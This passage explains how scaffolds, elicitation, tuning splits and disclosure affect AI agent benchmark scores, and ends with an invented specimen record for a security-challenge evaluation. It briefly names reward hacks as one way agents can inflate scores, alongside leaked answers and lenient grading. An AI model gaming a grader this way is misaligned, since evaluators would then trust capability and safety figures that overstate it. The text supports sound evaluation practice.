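The right scaffold depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Zhu and colleagues draw an analogy to motor racing, where a test bench can rank engines but a lap time also depends on the car, driver and tyres. When an evaluator compares models, the prompts, tools, memory and limits are test conditions and should be the same for every model. When the evaluator compares complete agents, each developer may choose those parts, and only the tasks, grading and resource rules need to match.

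### Comparing models

A simple scaffold shared by all the models is usually the best choice for this purpose. It removes differences in tuning, and other researchers can rerun it on later models.

A shared scaffold can still favour some models. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tests on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse browser scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A scaffold's prompt can also contradict the benchmark's instructions. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, requires agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold's prompt required them to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer treated the explanation as an answer.

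General-purpose scaffolds also tend to produce lower scores. The leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold scored lower than a specialised one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, though it was usually cheaper. Low scores matter less when the aim is only to compare models, unless the scaffold is so weak that every model fails the same tasks. A second scaffold of a different kind is a good check, and for ranking models it can be more useful than adding tasks.

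### Predicting how a product will perform

To predict how a product will perform, an evaluator should test the scaffold that customers will use, with the same tools, permissions and spending limits. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical blog post, argues that much of the recent progress in practice came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR should test models in them as well as in its own scaffold. METR (2026) had already tested a few models this way and found no advantage over its own scaffold, though tests without a user are weak evidence about interactive work.

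A product test goes out of date quickly, because a company can change the prompts or tools without changing the model. It also can't show how much of the result is due to the model.

A success rate alone is a poor guide to whether a product is useful. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are harmful and hard to spot. Showing a success rate that high with 95% confidence would take 149 successes in a row. Some failures also do more harm than others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, while web benchmarks typically give such an agent a zero, the same score as one that declines to answer. A product evaluation should therefore count harmful actions separately.

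### Bounding what a model could do

Someone who misuses a model can try many scaffolds and keep the one that works. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do in the worst case therefore needs to elicit its capabilities thoroughly by trying several scaffolds, tuning each one, allowing a large token budget and reporting the best result.

Let $B(M,s)$ be the true success rate of model $M$ with scaffold and settings $s$. The model's capability under the best possible elicitation is

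$$C(M) = \max_{s} B(M,s)$$

and the elicitation gap for a particular scaffold $s_0$ is $C(M) - B(M,s_0)$. The gap can't be negative, so a score from a weak scaffold is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Nobody can calculate $C(M)$ itself, because there is no limit to the scaffolds someone might build.

If an agent fails 20 out of 20 dangerous tasks, its success rate on similar tasks is probably below 14%. That limit doesn't apply to the same model in a better scaffold. Some of the failures may also have little to do with ability. On three of its benchmarks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed runs, but couldn't determine how many of those runs would otherwise have succeeded.

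A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are real. Leaked answers, lenient grading, reward hacks and luck on a small set of tasks can all push the score above the model's true ability, so evaluators have to check successes as well as failures.

Searching for the best scaffold takes staff time and has no clear stopping point. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, a little work on the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR said it could not confidently set an upper bound on what the models could do. A safety decision therefore needs a margin above the measured score, or other evidence.

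In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the risk to be low partly by extrapolating time horizons aggressively over the next six months. It also read the model's reasoning and relied on statements from OpenAI, including some about elicitation. METR says in its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on information from OpenAI, which developed the model.

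METR's time horizons aren't strict lower bounds, because errors in the human times can move them either way. The people who attempt the tasks have less background knowledge than someone doing similar work in their job, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long, which would make the horizons too long. But METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them would lengthen the estimates. Using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would also raise them by about 25%. METR warns readers not to treat its published list as a complete record of the most capable models.

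### A forecast with low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, treated elicitation as a separate variable. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%, so the elicitation gap was at least 29 percentage points.

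Tools and prompts probably don't account for all of that. The simple scaffold stopped after 2 million tokens or 50 messages, which is only about 25 actions if each takes two messages. The best public scaffolds typically used more computing power, and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying.

The researchers then made two forecasts of the benchmark score for January 2026. They fitted a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, and an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote between two models' answers. The forecast was 54% using only results from the simple scaffold, and 87% when they added the best public results.

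The low forecast was well below what models achieved. By July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had already reached 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. The high forecast was closer to the 80.8% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which was available by February 2026. The 33-point gap between the forecasts seems to have been too wide, because newer models depended less on the scaffold. For Cybench, a set of security tasks, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues suspected that the gap was smaller because people had put less work into tuning agents for Cybench.

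### How tuning can overfit

A scaffold overfits when its advantage depends on the tasks its designers tuned it on. This can happen by chance alone. Suppose an evaluator tries five equally good scaffolds, each with a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The best of the five will score about 58% on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the scaffold's success rate by about 8 points, because it would score about 50% on new tasks.

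Designers can also overfit by reading failed runs and adding an instruction to fix each one. Some of these instructions, such as a reminder to run the tests, will help on other tasks, but others will amount to hints about the benchmark.

In the worst case, a scaffold contains test tasks, as τ-bench's few-shot scaffold did. It loads worked examples from a file and puts them in the prompt. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team had spent about $1,000 on runs before it found the leak by searching its logs. The team didn't measure how much the leak raised scores, and the effect could have differed between models. The file was for the airline tasks, the only ones the team ran, so the finding doesn't show whether the retail examples have the same fault. Comparing a scaffold's prompts and example files with the test tasks before the first run would be an easy way to catch such leaks.

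The main remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and measure on another:

1. Divide the tasks before any tuning, and keep related ones together. For SWE-bench, that means putting all the tasks from one software project on the same side.
2. Choose the scaffold, prompts and settings using only the development tasks.
3. Freeze everything and run the test tasks.
4. Report both scores, along with the number of scaffolds tried.

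METR's process follows this pattern, but the separation isn't always perfect. METR often has to restart test runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and the evaluator who makes the repair has already seen some results. Applying the same repair to every agent being compared reduces the risk of bias.

Dividing a benchmark also makes the test set smaller. For a benchmark as small as CORE-Bench Hard, it may be better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep all 45 tasks for testing. Separate test tasks don't help if the model memorised them during training.

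### Locked and factorial protocols

In their 2026 position paper, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a description of the scaffold. Their "Harness Card" has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card for their own full scaffold includes a limit of 50 steps, a context of 32,000 tokens and three retries after a failed tool call.

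Such details let readers look for other explanations of a result. In that experiment, the models could write at most 4,096 tokens per reply, which is low for a model that reasons at length. A reply cut off at the limit may be malformed, and the three scaffolds handled malformed replies differently. Some of the full scaffold's advantage may come from recovering from truncated replies. Counting the replies that hit the limit would settle this. The card has no fields for the output limit, model version or reasoning effort, so an evaluator has to report those as well.

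Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In a locked protocol, every model runs in the same specified scaffold, and the ranking applies only to that scaffold. In a factorial protocol, the evaluator runs every model in every scaffold and reports how much the model and the scaffold each affect the results. The smallest factorial protocol has two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, environment, grading, model settings and stopping rules held constant.

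If $B_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ in scaffold $j$, the interaction is

$$(B_{11} - B_{21}) - (B_{12} - B_{22})$$

which is zero when the gap between the models is the same in both scaffolds. In the earlier example, model A scored 50% and 60% while model B scored 60% and 50%, so the interaction is $(50-60)-(60-50)$, or −20 points. With 100 tasks and one run for each combination, the standard error of this figure is about 10 points if the results are independent. So large an interaction would only just stand out from chance. Running the same tasks in all four combinations helps, but a small grid can still miss interactions large enough to reverse a ranking.

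Varying the scaffold multiplies the number of runs, which raises the cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran most combinations only once because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. It left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because the estimated cost was about $20,000. Hardy and colleagues say such costs are why many combinations are missing from their data. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues report spending a total of $216 to run nine combinations on 100 coding tasks. Cost is therefore a good reason to test fewer combinations on expensive benchmarks, but a weak reason never to vary the scaffold.

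The company behind a proprietary agent may refuse to publish its prompts or retry rules. Zhang, Xu and colleagues expect companies to keep competing on their scaffolds, which makes a universal standard unlikely. An outside evaluator can still record the product's version, the date, the settings and the tokens used, and may be able to log the requests the agent sends to the model. These records are enough to support a claim about the product on that date, but usually not to explain which part of the scaffold produced the result.

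A locked scaffold can handicap a model trained to use different tools, as happened with gpt-oss. Letting every model use its developer's scaffold avoids this, but the evaluation then compares complete agents. A factorial design can run each model in a neutral scaffold and in every developer's scaffold, where the software allows it.

Disclosure alone also doesn't stop a developer from trying ten scaffolds and publishing the best score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such deliberate selection remains an open problem. Reporting the number of scaffolds tried would help, though readers would have to trust the developer's count.

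### What papers and developers disclose

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The audit identified 18,574 such papers and obtained the full text of 4,766, about half of them medical. A language model then extracted each paper's description of its set-up.

Only 36 of the 3,052 papers they could assess on this point, or 1.18%, disclosed every setting that applied to the model. The share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026. Individual settings varied widely:

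| Item | Papers that disclosed it (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2 |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4 |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6 |

Many of the papers in the 94% probably describe studies that asked a chatbot single questions, and their authors may not have thought to say that it had no tools. The figure therefore doesn't show that 94% concealed tool use, and the audit is better evidence about applied research in general than about agent benchmarks. Authors can also disclose details outside the paper. In a pilot audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the code repositories for MLE-bench and OSWorld contained more of the relevant information than the papers did.

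Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and suggest that journals reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed, and whether reasoning was on. They chose reasoning because most recent papers omit it, but in their own data even more papers omitted tool use. For agent evaluations, reporting the scaffold and tools should be mandatory too.

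AI companies publish many of the first scores for new models in announcements and in system cards, the reports that describe a model's tests and risks, but they disclose their methods unevenly. Anthropic reported that its 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 was an average of 25 trials, so little of the score is due to run-to-run luck. McFadyen and colleagues found that published results often omit token budgets. OpenAI's effort labels are also hard to interpret, because the company doesn't publish how many reasoning tokens its "low", "medium" and "high" settings allow.

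Published scores are often hard to compare for the same reason. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* looked for earlier results on nine benchmarks for the models it tested. Only two of the nine had results for four or more of those models in the same scaffold.

### A specimen record

The record below describes an invented evaluation on the InterCode security challenges. It includes what another team would need to repeat the evaluation and the results they would need for comparison. A repeat could still differ if the provider changed or retired the model.

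| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Lower bound on the model's ability to solve security exercises alone; no comparison with other models |
| Model and access | Exact dated identifier; developer's own API, with the endpoint named; 2–4 November 2026 |
| Generation settings | Reasoning effort "high"; temperature 1.0; top-p 1.0; up to 64,000 output tokens per reply; earlier reasoning sent back with every call |
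| Tasks | 78 challenges: 18 for development, 60 for the test; benchmark version and task lists attached |
| Environment | Docker image identified by its hash; 2 processor cores; 4 GB of memory; no internet access |
| Scaffold | Inspect's `react()`; exact versions of Inspect and all other packages; code attached |
| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt, task template and continuation message attached |
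| Tools | Shell, Python and `submit`, through native tool calls; definitions attached; 180 seconds per command; output cut to 16,000 characters |
| Context | Summary compaction at 90% of a 400,000-token window; the same model writes the summaries; summary prompt attached |
| Limits | 2 million tokens per attempt, counting all input and output; 3 hours of working time; no message or turn limit |
| Submissions | One per attempt, with no feedback |
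| Errors and refusals | Up to 3 retries after a content-filter stop and 5 after a failed request; restart after a server crash (2 cases) |
| Repetitions | 3 independent attempts at each task, all counted |
| Scoring | Exact match between the target flag and the submitted answer; scorer code attached |
| Tuning | 4 scaffold versions tried on the development tasks over 25 staff hours; final version frozen before the test; it solved 13 of 18 development tasks |
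| Manual checks | Staff read all failures and 40 successes; no reward hacks found and no scores changed |
| Result | 126 of 180 attempts succeeded (70%); standard error 5.2 points, calculated across tasks; 95% interval 60% to 80% |
| Results by task | 36 tasks solved three times, 5 twice, 8 once and 11 never |
| Failed attempts | 30 wrong answers, 19 at the token limit, 5 refusals |
| Use of resources | 162 million tokens; $148 at the provider's prices on those dates |
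| Logs | All 180 trajectories, including raw model output and errors, in a public archive |
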